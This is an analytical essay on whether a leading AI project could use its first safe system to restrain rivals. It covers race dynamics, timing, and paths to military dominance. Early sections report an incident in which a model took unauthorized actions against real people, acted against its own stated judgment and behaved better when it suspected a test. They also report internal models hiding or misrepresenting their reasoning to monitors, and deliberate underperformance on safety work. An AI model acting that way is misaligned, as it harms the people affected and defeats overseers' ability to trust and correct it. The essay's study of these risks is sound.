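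Evaluators are also finding it harder to tell how limited the models are. Before Claude Mythos 5's release in June, METR (2026) tried to put a quick upper bound on the model's abilities by running it on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, but failed. METR still thought the model was probably unable to automate research projects lasting several weeks, because it had seen the model misread subtle instructions and misjudge which results mattered. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for speeding up AI research were getting harder to measure as they improved.

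A warning threshold helps only if somebody notices when a model has crossed it. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed that the July models carried a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. In METR's earlier review of the February report, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, they did not think Anthropic had adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was very low. A developer that relies on its system being weak could therefore start using it before discovering that it isn't weak.

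#### The incident at the AI Security Institute

In July 2026, an accident during a test gave researchers a rare look at how a leading model behaves towards real people. AISI had set several models a hacking challenge on a simulated network. It gave them access to the real internet and switched off some safety filters to find out what they could do. In ten of the 122 runs covered by AISI's *Incident Report*, an AI agent took unauthorized action against real people or organizations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of the ten to Mythos 5, out of 43 runs with that model. AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems and contained the incident within about an hour. It found no real-world harm.

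A single incident could be a fluke, so researchers at AISI rebuilt the situation in simulation and ran it again. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* that the model often concluded, for unsound reasons, that its targets were part of the exercise. It often attacked even in situations where it said, when researchers asked it directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies showed similar but milder problems.

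Asking a model what it should do is therefore not enough, because Mythos 5 could often give the right answer and then act against it. Its invalid excuses also make it harder to monitor models by reading their reasoning, since the reasoning can make a wrong action sound innocent.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames this incident and three earlier ones on poor operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The company had already described both problems in documents that accompanied earlier models. Finding a fault in a system like this doesn't mean that its developers know how to remove it.

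Newer Claude models attacked less often in the simulations, but they also remarked more often that they were being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from this awareness. A model that respects limits only when it suspects a test would produce the same results as one that has learned to respect them. AISI (2026) defines alignment as reliably acting as intended, including respecting the limits a model has been given, and a test that the model can recognize gives little evidence that it does so reliably.

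Larger tests would help only partly. If a system misbehaves in none of n independent trials, we can be 95% confident that its true rate of misbehaviour is below about 3/n. Three thousand clean trials would therefore put the rate below about one in a thousand, but a guardian that made a million decisions a day could still misbehave nearly a thousand times a day. The estimate also holds only if the trials resemble real use, and no trial can give a system a real chance to take control of the world.

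#### Doubts inside the companies

The models that outsiders have tested are not the most capable ones. In the Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reports that many employees of the two companies no longer believe their strongest internal models can be released safely. More than two dozen people familiar with the debates told Mills about models that were difficult, perhaps impossible, to control in internal tests, and that sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for human monitors. Some thought researchers could fix these problems, while others wanted to stop training new models.

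This is weaker evidence than AISI's, because the sources are anonymous and the article gives no details of the tests. Worried employees may also be more willing than satisfied ones to talk to a reporter. But the sources can see the models, and their doubts are about the kind of model a leading project would use as its first system. Staff at some companies have discussed keeping such models for internal use only. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". A first system would do much of its work inside the project, with access to the project's code and computers, so a ban on public release would leave most of the danger in place.

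Cotra writes that researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether an AI might try to undermine human control, and that it is hard to tell whether companies have merely trained their models to do well on the existing alignment tests. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks that no single method has better than even odds of working.

#### Convincing outsiders

Even if a leading project knew that its system was aligned, other people would have to trust its claim unless they could see the evidence. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), evaluators with unusually good access to the company were free to publish their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other developers.

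That is a sensible reason, but the strategy makes the problem worse. A project protects its lead by keeping its system's workings secret, which withholds the evidence outsiders need to trust it. A government deciding whether to tolerate somebody else's guardian would want at least as much evidence as METR had, yet it might be one of the parties the project most wants to keep its secrets from. Inspectors who see everything and publish only their conclusions would partly solve this, provided all sides trust them.

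### Letting each system supervise the next

People may be unable to check a system far more capable than they are, so many researchers hope to avoid checking one directly. They would align an AI only a little more capable than the people checking it, then have that AI help align a slightly more capable one, and so on. The first system would only need to be good enough to start this chain.

Small risks accumulate over successive handovers. If each handover has a 95% chance of preserving alignment, the chance that ten in a row all preserve it is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. To raise that to 90%, each handover would have to succeed about 99% of the time. These figures also assume that the first system is aligned. If the chance of that is only 80%, the 60% falls to about 48%.

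The usual reply is that the chance of success can rise with each handover, because each generation may be better than the last at research, at reading its successor's internal workings, and at inventing tests. If the first handover has a 5% chance of failing and each later one has half the chance of the one before, all ten handovers succeed with a chance of about 90%. But each successor is also harder to check than the last. If the chance of failure starts at 5% and grows by a fifth each time, the chance that all ten succeed is only 24%. The outcome depends on whether checking improves faster than the systems become harder to check, and nobody has good data on that over several generations.

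Several things could make a handover more likely to succeed. Checking work is often easier than producing it. A project can run thousands of copies of the older system to examine a single successor, give those copies the successor's weights, and test the successor in situations it cannot tell from real ones. People can also slow down the process, repeat a failed handover, or keep the successor under restrictions while they look for problems. If they catch half of the failures in time, a 95% chance of success per handover rises to 97.5%, and the chance that all of ten handovers succeed rises to 78%.

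The simple multiplication can also be too optimistic, because one bad handover affects all the later ones. A misaligned supervisor might overlook a successor's faults, or help give the successor aims like its own. The people in charge would see a series of successful checks, each done by a system that its predecessor had approved.

Supervisors also need to be good at safety research. *AI #194* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reported in November that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra underperforms on safety research tasks. If future models share this weakness, AI will speed up the development of its successors more than the checking of them. Anthropic's risk report treats deliberate underperformance spread thinly over many tasks as a separate threat. This would be hard to notice because each piece of work would look only slightly disappointing. AI already plays a small part in assessing itself, since the report includes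 Claude's review of the company's argument about misalignment.

The supervisor would probably be a team of agents rather than one system, but having many agents does not guarantee careful checking. Copies of the same model may all miss the same fault. A thousand copies may also check the dangerous part less well than one would if each relies on the others to check it.

A project could make one agent responsible for safety, as human organizations often do with a staff member. That might help when agents neglect a check they are willing to do. It would not help if the agents were trying to get the successor passed, and a misaligned system in charge of safety would be very well placed to let it through.

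## How long a lead the strategy needs

Checking a system, repeating a failed handover and keeping a successor under restrictions all take time. A project with rivals must finish this work and put the system to use before its lead runs out.

### The timing condition

Imagine a clock that starts on the day the leading project first has a system capable enough to restrain or withstand later systems. The project needs s months to make this system safe and confirm that it is safe, then d months to put it to work. A rival reaches dangerous ability g months after the clock starts. The project finishes in time only if

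s + d < g

A project with a nine-month lead that needs four months for safety work and three for deployment has two months to spare. If the safety work takes seven months, its rival becomes dangerous a month before the project is ready.

Preparation can shorten both s and d, because they include only the work left when the clock starts. Researchers can develop safety methods on weaker systems, and governments can decide in advance what they would let the first system do. But d can easily be long. Seven months into Project Glasswing, most of the reported flaws were still unpatched.

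The gap g can also be shorter than the lead, because causing a catastrophe may take less ability than preventing one. If a rival can become dangerous with a system four months less advanced than the one the leader needs for protection, a four-month lead leaves the leader no time (g = 0).

Nobody knows s, d or g in advance, and the project may fail even if the condition holds on average. Suppose safety and deployment together take either 4 or 12 months, the gap is either 6 or 12 months, and all four combinations are equally likely. The work takes 8 months on average and the gap averages 9 months, but the project has a 50% chance of finishing in time, because it does so only if the work takes 4 months.

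### Leads in ability, computing power and time

A developer leads in ability if its system is better, and in computing power if it has more or better chips for training and running systems. It leads in time if its rivals will need months to get to where it is now. The timing condition needs a lead in time, which nobody can observe directly because it depends on how fast the rivals will move. People usually estimate it from a lead in ability:

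lead in months = 12 × gap in ability ÷ rival's yearly progress

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* makes such an estimate possible by combining many benchmarks into a single scale. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November 2026 (*Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, 2026), scored 174. Two days later, *The Epoch Brief* reported that the previous record was 169, held by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. An Epoch analysis from September estimated that the best score was growing by about 14 points a year. At that rate, the five-point gap equals 12 × 5/14 months of progress, or a little over four months.

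The gap disappeared much sooner. Eight days after Fable's release, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that OpenAI's newer model roughly tied with Fable. OpenAI had been improving on GPT-6 Astra ever since it finished that model, so it did not do four months of work in eight days. Because developers release their progress in jumps, comparing the latest releases makes a developer look furthest ahead just after it has released something.

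Release dates can also mislead because companies test models for different lengths of time before releasing them. Suppose one developer releases a model after five months of testing, and a competitor releases an equal model a week later after one month of testing. The first developer appears to lead by one week but actually finished its model about four months earlier. If the testing times were reversed, the first developer would be nearly four months behind. This matters in practice because Mills reports that OpenAI and Anthropic hold models far more powerful than their public ones, so either company could be well ahead even if their public models are equal.

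A single score also hides differences between abilities. Hong found that neither of the two top models met Epoch's standard for an employee when Epoch tried them on its own work. A developer could lead the index without being the best at what the strategy needs, such as finding hidden data centres or doing reliable safety research. A rival with a lower score could already be better at designing pathogens.

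With these reservations, the timing condition looks hard to meet on current figures. If g is about four months and deployment takes three, the project has about one month to make its system safe. If deployment takes as long as Glasswing has taken so far, the project is too late even if its system is safe from the start.

### Takeoff speed cuts both ways

In a fast takeoff, the same lead in time becomes a much larger lead in ability. Suppose two developers follow the same path, with the rival six months behind. At a steady pace, the leader stays half a year's progress ahead. Now suppose each developer's pace starts doubling every three months once it reaches a certain point, because its AI is doing more and more of the research. The table shows progress from that point, measured in years of progress at the old pace.

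| Months after the leader's takeoff begins | Leader | Rival | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| 12 | 5.4 | 1.1 | 4.3 |
| 18 | 22.7 | 5.4 | 17.3 |

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks a lead of only months could be decisive because after a year, a six-month lead has become a gap of more than four years' progress.

As progress speeds up, safety researchers have less time to study each system before the next one replaces it. A year into this takeoff, the leader is moving at sixteen times its old pace, so researchers have about three weeks to study what used to be a year's worth of progress.

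The leader can pause to let safety work catch up, but its advantage shrinks while it does. If it stops at month 12 with 5.4 years of progress, the rival reaches the same point at month 18, so a gap that looked like four years lasts only six months. The leader can use those months to extend its advantage in ability or to make its system safe, but not both, unless AI speeds up safety work as much as it speeds up everything else.

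The leader stays six months ahead in this example because the rival's takeoff depends only on the rival's own AI. If the leader speeds up because of something available to everyone, such as a published method or a better chip, the rival speeds up at the same time and closes the gap sooner. A five-point gap lasts about four months if the rival gains 14 points a year, but only about two if it gains 28.

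Physical processes limit how much a fast takeoff can help with deployment. Takahashi (2023), in *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence*, points out that new hardware requires physical experiments, which can't run faster than the process they study, and that detailed simulations are often even slower. Takahashi also writes that a temporary advantage, even one gained by luck, can become permanent if its holder converts it into something decisive before the others catch up. Otherwise, on this view, the earlier balance returns, even if the gap in ability was large.

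### Whether a fast takeoff is coming

The best evidence on takeoff speed comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed its employees and examined internal data. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. It guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

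The central measurement was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, on which scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The internal models' scores rule out the possibility that progress jumped once, when Mythos appeared, and otherwise kept to its old pace. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that one could still argue this from the public models alone.

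METR's estimate fell to 1.4 when it included models from every developer. The drop might suggest that Anthropic was pulling away from the others. According to Bot Mutiny, METR offered two other explanations, which were that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low or that other companies may tune their models more to benchmarks. Outsiders cannot easily choose between these explanations, because METR said that even people who saw the redacted evidence could interpret much of it in several ways.

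Doubling the pace of progress takes far more than doubling the speed of researchers. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works through the reasons:

1. Progress comes from better algorithms and from more computing power for training. If only the algorithms speed up, they must improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the total. For instance, if each source used to supply half of the progress, algorithms would have to improve three times as fast.
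2. Researchers also need computing power for experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, speeding up algorithms by a certain factor requires speeding up labour by the square of that factor. Cotra allows for a factor of 2 to 3, which means 4 to 9 times as much labour.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the requirement keeps rising. Cotra's guess for today is about 10 times.

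In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said AI made them about 12 times as fast, which fits this surprisingly well. Cotra thinks that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation points to superintelligence within a year.

The AI Futures Project changed its forecasts within days. Before METR's assessment, even Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, gave only a 50% chance of a "superhuman AI researcher" before 2029. AI reaches this milestone roughly when a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. In November's *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that AI would probably reach it in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI would surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

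They used several methods, most of which gave a date in 2027. A straight-line extrapolation of AI's judgement about which research to pursue gave the second half of 2027, while extrapolating what employees say about their own productivity gave mid-2028. Their full model, restricted to simulated futures in which AI had already sped up progress by 1.7 times, gave a median of February 2027. Even with the most aggressive settings, the same model had put the chance of such a speed-up by November 2026 at less than 4%, so it is odd to rely on it to date the next milestone. They acknowledged that they had not worked out why it had been wrong.

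Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, at first largely endorsed METR's findings but came to doubt that AI explained so much of the acceleration. A company whose researchers become more productive would naturally give them more computing power for experiments, and METR did not rule this out. In one model, doubling the growth of experimental computing power speeds up overall progress by a factor of 1.24 with no extra help from AI.

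Tadepalli also tested the employees' claims by working out what they would imply. If AI made each researcher seven times as fast, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best models. OpenAI asked its own staff a similar question, and the median researcher would give up 40% of headcount, or 30% of the team's computing power, to keep using frontier AI instead of an older model. Tadepalli calculates that this implies AI makes researchers only about 1.3 times as fast. The comparison is imperfect, because OpenAI is a different company and its staff compared new AI with old AI rather than with none, but people probably exaggerate when asked how many times faster they have become.

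Benchmarks may also overstate how well AI does real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared forecasts with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. The forecasts estimate the longest task AI can complete with 80% reliability, measured by the time a person would need. Estimates from benchmarks were 33 times as long as OpenAI's own figure for real work and 41 times as long as Google's. Those in the original *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's scenario for how superintelligence might arrive, were more than 110 times as long as either company's figure. Benchmark tasks have clear goals and automatic scoring, which research seldom has.

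Even if AI takes over AI research, progress might not keep accelerating. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) thinks METR's findings count against the view that extra research labour is almost useless without faster growth in computing power. The findings do not test the more moderate view that computing power caps the speed-up at several times today's pace, and Davidson concludes that "it could still go either way". If such a cap exists, a lead would produce a moderate gap in ability, not the enormous one in the table above.

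The sceptics have good reasons to doubt that superintelligence will arrive in 2027, but they have not shown that it won't. Their arguments are stronger against the size of AI's contribution than against the acceleration itself, which Tadepalli accepts. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He thinks a plan is bad if it assumes more time than that or has no fallback for a slower takeoff. A careful project could therefore have to start using its lead within about a year, before anyone has the safety methods it would need. A slower takeoff would allow more preparation, but a lead of a few months might then give the first system too little advantage to restrain anyone.

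### How racing uses up a lead

The discussion so far has assumed that the leader's actions don't affect the rival's pace. But developers can speed up by taking fewer precautions, and the leader has to allow for this. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) built a simple mathematical model of such a race in *Racing to the Precipice*.

In the model, n teams compete to build the first AI. Each team has an ability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of precaution p between 0 and 1. Its score is c − p, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability p and causes a disaster with probability 1 − p. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team values a rival's success as much as its own, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

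The number µ measures how much ability matters. When µ is 1, a team that drops all precautions can make up for the largest possible difference in ability. When µ is large, dropping them helps very little.

Suppose two teams know nothing about anyone's ability, including their own. If they take equal precautions, each has an even chance of winning. A team that lowers p by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth pe to it, since p is the chance that the AI works and e is what the team loses if the other side builds it. But in the half of cases where the team would have won anyway, the risk of disaster rises by ε. The team stops cutting when the gain equals the cost:

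pe/µ = 1/2, so p = µ/(2e)

With µ = 1 and e = 1, both teams choose p = 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%.

If both teams know everyone's ability, their choices depend on the gap Δ between their abilities. When the stronger team takes precaution p, the weaker team has to take Δ less to win. Its payoff would then be p − Δ, compared with p(1 − e) if it let the stronger team win. These are equal when p = Δ/e, so at that level the weaker team has no reason to try. If the stronger team took any more precaution, the weaker team would be tempted to overtake it.

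Armstrong and colleagues solved the model for any number of teams and also covered the case where each team knows only its own ability x. In the formulas, A stands for en − e + 1, and p never exceeds 1.

| What teams know | Winner's precaution | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's ability | µ/(en) | 1 − µ/(en) if µ < en, otherwise 0 |
| Their own ability | x/A | 1 − nµ/((n + 1)A) if µ < A, otherwise Aⁿ/((n + 1)µⁿ) |
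| Everyone's ability | Δ/e | 1 − µ/(e(n + 1)) if µ < e, otherwise 1 − µ/(e(n + 1)) + (µ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n + 1)µⁿ) |

With µ = 1, these formulas give the following chances of disaster.

| Teams | Enmity | Teams know nobody's ability | Teams know their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

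Lower enmity always reduces the danger, because a team that minds a rival's success less has less reason to take risks. Adding teams usually increases the danger, except when teams know only their own ability and ability matters a great deal. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. With µ = 5 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five cuts the chance of disaster from 3% to about 1.3%.

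The most surprising result is that the risk is always lowest when teams know nobody's ability, including their own, since a team that does not know it is behind has no reason to take desperate risks. Knowing every team's ability can be better or worse than knowing only one's own. With two hostile teams and µ = 2, the risk is 0% if they know neither ability, 33% if each knows only its own, and 42% if each knows both. Armstrong and colleagues explain that when teams know only their own ability, the winner is dangerous only if it is weak, and a weak team can win only if every team is weak. When teams know everyone's ability, the winner takes risks whenever another team is close behind, however able both are.

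For the strategy, the most useful formula is p = Δ/e, where p is the leader's level of safety, Δ is its lead, and e is the enmity between the competitors. Like the timing condition, it relates the precautions a project can take to its lead and its competition. If the rival thinks losing is as bad as a disaster, e is 1, and a leader with Δ = 0.3 can reach only p = 0.3, which leaves a 70% chance of causing a catastrophe. If enmity falls to 0.3, the same lead allows complete safety. A leading project could therefore gain as much from making its victory acceptable to its rivals as from extending its lead. A project that plans to shut its rivals down is likely to make its victory less acceptable to them.

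The model assumes that every team judges its own risk correctly, whereas real developers tend to underestimate theirs and so would cut more corners than the model's teams do. It also assumes that abilities stay fixed and that the race ends with the first AI, so no later systems need restraining. It doesn't allow one team to be more conscientious than the others. A team that always took full precautions would win only if it was ahead of the next team by more than the precautions set it back, which is the strategy's second premise.

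It is also unclear how much information about developers' progress should be public. Developers can see from public rankings such as Epoch's who is close behind them, and in the model this can make them more reckless. But outsiders need the same rankings to judge the danger, and Armstrong and colleagues warn that secrecy can make it harder for teams to build trust and reach agreements.

### What keeps a rival behind

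A lead in computing power is the easiest kind to see and the hardest to copy, since stealing a file doesn't give a rival more or better chips. Epoch AI estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026) that one of China's largest AI data centres has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of energy, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best ones are less energy-efficient.

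However, the gap in ability is smaller than the gap in computing power. A developer with 7% of the leader's computing power would need algorithms about fourteen times as efficient to match it. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025) estimated that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. At that rate, a developer starting with the leader's current algorithms would need about a year and a half to make up the difference. Yet AISI found that the best open-weight models, which are Chinese, were only four to seven months behind the best closed models in cybersecurity.

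Part of the discrepancy comes from comparing two buildings, which is a poor measure of how much computing power each developer uses to train a model. The open-weight figure also covers just one field and leaves out the closed companies' unreleased models. But developers who are behind also have an advantage, because they know which approaches worked and can read published research, hire people from the leader, and train on its models' outputs.

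Evidence from inside Anthropic supports the view that ideas matter more than chips. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that algorithmic progress had been the main source of growth in capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and outsiders have typically overestimated this number. A lead based on ideas is fragile because a single employee who changes jobs can take the important ones along. Anthropic's redactions from METR's assessment suggest that it also considers such a lead fragile.

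Computing power still helps a leader stay ahead. Kaplan calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because researchers need it to find out which ideas work. As AI takes over more of the research, a developer with more chips can also run more AI researchers. A rival that obtained all of the leader's ideas might therefore fall behind again if it lacked the computing power for the experiments that lead to new ones.

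If that effect were already strong, the companies with the best internal AI should be pulling away from the rest. Google DeepMind's recovery is evidence against this. Tadepalli had come to see AI as a race between OpenAI and Anthropic, because their better internal models would keep them ahead. In May 2026, their best public models were far better than Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash. By November, Google's newest Gemini models were competitive with theirs. A large public lead can therefore disappear in six months. However, Google may still be behind in private, and because it has enormous computing power, its recovery is weak evidence of what a rival with less of it could do.

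The timing condition depends on the nearest dangerous rival, so g can vary widely with who counts as one. Between the leading American companies, it may be weeks. If those companies merged their projects or agreed to wait for one another, the nearest rival would be whoever came next, and the gap might grow to several months. No foreseeable technical breakthrough would lengthen the lead as much. In the race model, fewer teams also usually means less risk.

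### Spending a lead on safety

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) gives a detailed picture of how a project might use its lead. The scenario has two endings, called "race" and "slowdown". In both, a fictional American company called OpenBrain is only months ahead of a Chinese rival when its researchers find evidence that its best AI is misaligned. In the race ending, the people in charge keep using the system because they fear losing the lead, and AI eventually kills nearly everyone.

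In the slowdown ending of AI 2027, OpenBrain restricts the suspect AI, confirms that it has been deceiving them, and shuts it down. The company goes back to an older, weaker model, brings in outside safety researchers, and trains new systems whose reasoning people can read. The American government gives OpenBrain most of the computing power of its domestic competitors, which helps it stay ahead while it does this work. OpenBrain then builds an aligned superintelligence in time to deal with China's misaligned one.

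In terms of the timing condition, OpenBrain accepts a longer s and partly makes up for it by lengthening g. The plan works only because the researchers need months rather than years to align the new systems. It also works because somebody noticed the problem and could prove it. Researchers who only suspected a problem might not have persuaded anyone to give up part of the lead.

Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the race ending first, then added the slowdown ending to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same starting point. They said the scenario was a forecast, not a recommendation. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted, and later revised the figure to about 75%. But by November 2026, if METR's figures were right, AI was speeding up research by an amount the scenario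 had not predicted until five months later.

Lifland and colleagues do not want a real company to rely on such a lead. They think companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher, and that China could probably steal the method for training one, and perhaps the weights. They call instead for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. In the slowdown ending, a single project has to finish its safety work before its rival catches up. If every developer paused together, safety researchers could take as long as the pause lasted.

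## Whether a lead gives enough power, and who would hold it

A project could build the first AGI and make it safe, yet still lack the power to stop anyone else. Many writers who think the first system could restrain later ones expect it to give its owner a decisive strategic advantage, meaning the ability to dominate the rest of the world with acceptable losses. If the owner used that ability and nobody could then overthrow them, they would have created what Bostrom calls a singleton.

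pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* defines a decisive advantage as a state's ability to disable every other state's nuclear arsenal at once without suffering unacceptable damage in return. A lead in the market falls far short of this. For about a week in November 2026, Anthropic alone had the highest-scoring public model, but this gave it no power to make OpenAI stop work. Military superiority is not enough either if a rival can deter its use. American forces are far stronger than North Korea's, but the United States has not made North Korea give up its nuclear weapons, partly because a war could kill huge numbers of people in South Korea and Japan.

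The strategy does not always need a decisive advantage. If every dangerous project were in one country, that country's courts and police could close them all. Helping people withstand dangerous AI also takes less power than stopping others from building it. But if a nuclear-armed state cannot be persuaded to stop building AGI, only a decisive advantage would be enough to stop it. The United States and China both have capable developers and nuclear weapons, so the strategy has to allow for this case.

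### Three views of what AI will do

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts expert opinion into three groups. The dominance doctrine is that whoever first builds superintelligence will control it and gain a decisive advantage over everyone else. The extinction doctrine is that superintelligence will be just as powerful, but people will lose control of it and it will probably wipe them out. The replacement doctrine is that AI will take over much of the work people do without letting one state overpower the others or ending civilization. Amadori and colleagues work at ControlAI, which campaigns against superintelligence, and at the AI company Conjecture. They acknowledge that many experts hedge between the doctrines.

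The most ambitious form of the strategy works only if the dominance doctrine is right about both power and control. People who hold the extinction doctrine deny that anyone will make the first system safe in time. People who hold the replacement doctrine deny that the system will be strong enough to restrain a major state, though most also see little need for it to.

Amadori and colleagues set out the case for dominance in three steps:

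1. AI takes over AI research, so the developer with the best AI also makes the fastest progress and the gap widens.
2. The leader uses its AI to design new weapons and to automate industry.
3. The leader can then disable its rivals' defences cheaply, or threaten to, and end their AI programmes.

### Whether the gap keeps widening

The first step assumes a fast takeoff, which would turn even a small lead into a large gap in ability. If a shortage of chips or energy slowed AI research, AI might help design and make better chips.

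Amadori and colleagues quote an Anthropic pitch deck, reported by TechCrunch, which predicted that companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up". That has not happened among public models, since both OpenAI and Google caught up with Anthropic during 2026.

These recoveries happened while people still led most AI research, so they are weaker evidence about what happens once AI leads it. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a critic of talk about an AI race, still finds it plausible that AI will at some point let the leader consolidate its advantage indefinitely. But the leader might run into diminishing returns. In a student dissertation, *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition*, Wu (2022) points out that a leader stuck at a bottleneck would improve slowly while its competitors caught up. The cap on research speed that Davidson considers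 possible would also keep the gap moderate.

### Turning a lead into weapons and factories

In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner argues that a short lead in superintelligence could give a decisive military advantage. His main example is the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but the US-led coalition had a technological lead of 20 to 30 years and won the ground war in 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, so he thinks a lead of one to three years could be just as decisive.

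The arithmetic works at the upper end of that range. At ten times the normal pace, a lead of two or three years is worth 20 to 30 years of ordinary progress. But the gap in public rankings in early November 2026 was about four months, which at the same pace is a little over three years of ordinary progress. A lead of that size would not guarantee victory, since armies routinely fight, and sometimes win, with equipment several years older than their enemy's.

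Beating an army is also easier than controlling what a country builds afterwards. After its defeat, Iraq had to admit international weapons inspectors, and it obstructed them until they left in 1998. A government that wanted to prevent secret AI projects in a defeated country would need inspectors too, and could face the same obstruction.

Aschenbrenner also expects AI and robots to automate industry, so that the leader's economy grows by tens of percent a year and its factories produce millions of missile interceptors and billions of drones. This also takes time. If AI made one of two equal economies grow by 30% a year while the other grew by 3%, the faster one would be about ten times as large after ten years, but only 12% larger after six months. If the slower country then got similar AI and grew just as fast, the leader's advantage would stay at 12%.

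Much faster growth would change this. If the leader's output doubled every month, it would be 64 times as large after six months. But mines, power stations and machine tools would have to grow that fast too. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* forecasts a century of technological progress in under ten years, with the fastest gains in mathematics and computer science but much slower ones in fields where experiments are slow or expensive.

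Aschenbrenner acknowledges there may be many such frictions, but thinks the leader would not need "godlike advances". He suggests the first superintelligences might be enough by themselves, before anyone had deployed them widely. They could hack into an enemy's forces and shut them down, threaten every enemy leader with small drone swarms, or design biological weapons.

Hacking is the most plausible of these for a project with a short lead, because software needs no factories. But its effects might not last. A government that recovered its computers after a month would know who had attacked it and might still have its missiles.

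### Nuclear deterrence

Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence would probably overcome nuclear deterrence. Better sensors could find the quietest submarines and mobile missile launchers, and millions of mouse-sized drones could slip into enemy territory and sabotage the weapons. Robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every missile that remained.

The attack would have to be almost perfect. Suppose a rival has 1,000 warheads, and the leader has a 99.9% chance of stopping each one. If these chances are independent, the chance of stopping them all is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. To raise that to 90%, the leader would need about a 99.99% chance of stopping each one. In practice, failures would come in clusters, because one missed submarine carries many warheads, and one wrong assumption about the rival's command network could make the whole attack fail.

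The leader could test its sensors and interceptors separately but could never rehearse the attack as a whole. Its government would have to trust an AI's assurance that the attack would work, and could lose several cities if the AI was wrong. A careful project would be less willing to accept that risk than a reckless one.

The leader might not have to attack, because a government that came to doubt its missiles would work might give in to a threat. But it might instead hide its weapons better, build more of them, let junior officers launch them, or strike first while they still worked.

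Wu gives a more general reason why a breakthrough might not bring dominance: turning a discovery into power takes time. Scientists discovered nuclear fission in 1938, and the United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945. Meanwhile, competitors can use the same science, and they need only enough of it to resist. Wu thinks resistance usually takes less time than domination. Even if development were ten times faster, the six and a half years from fission to the bomb would become about eight months, which is longer than recent leads in AI.

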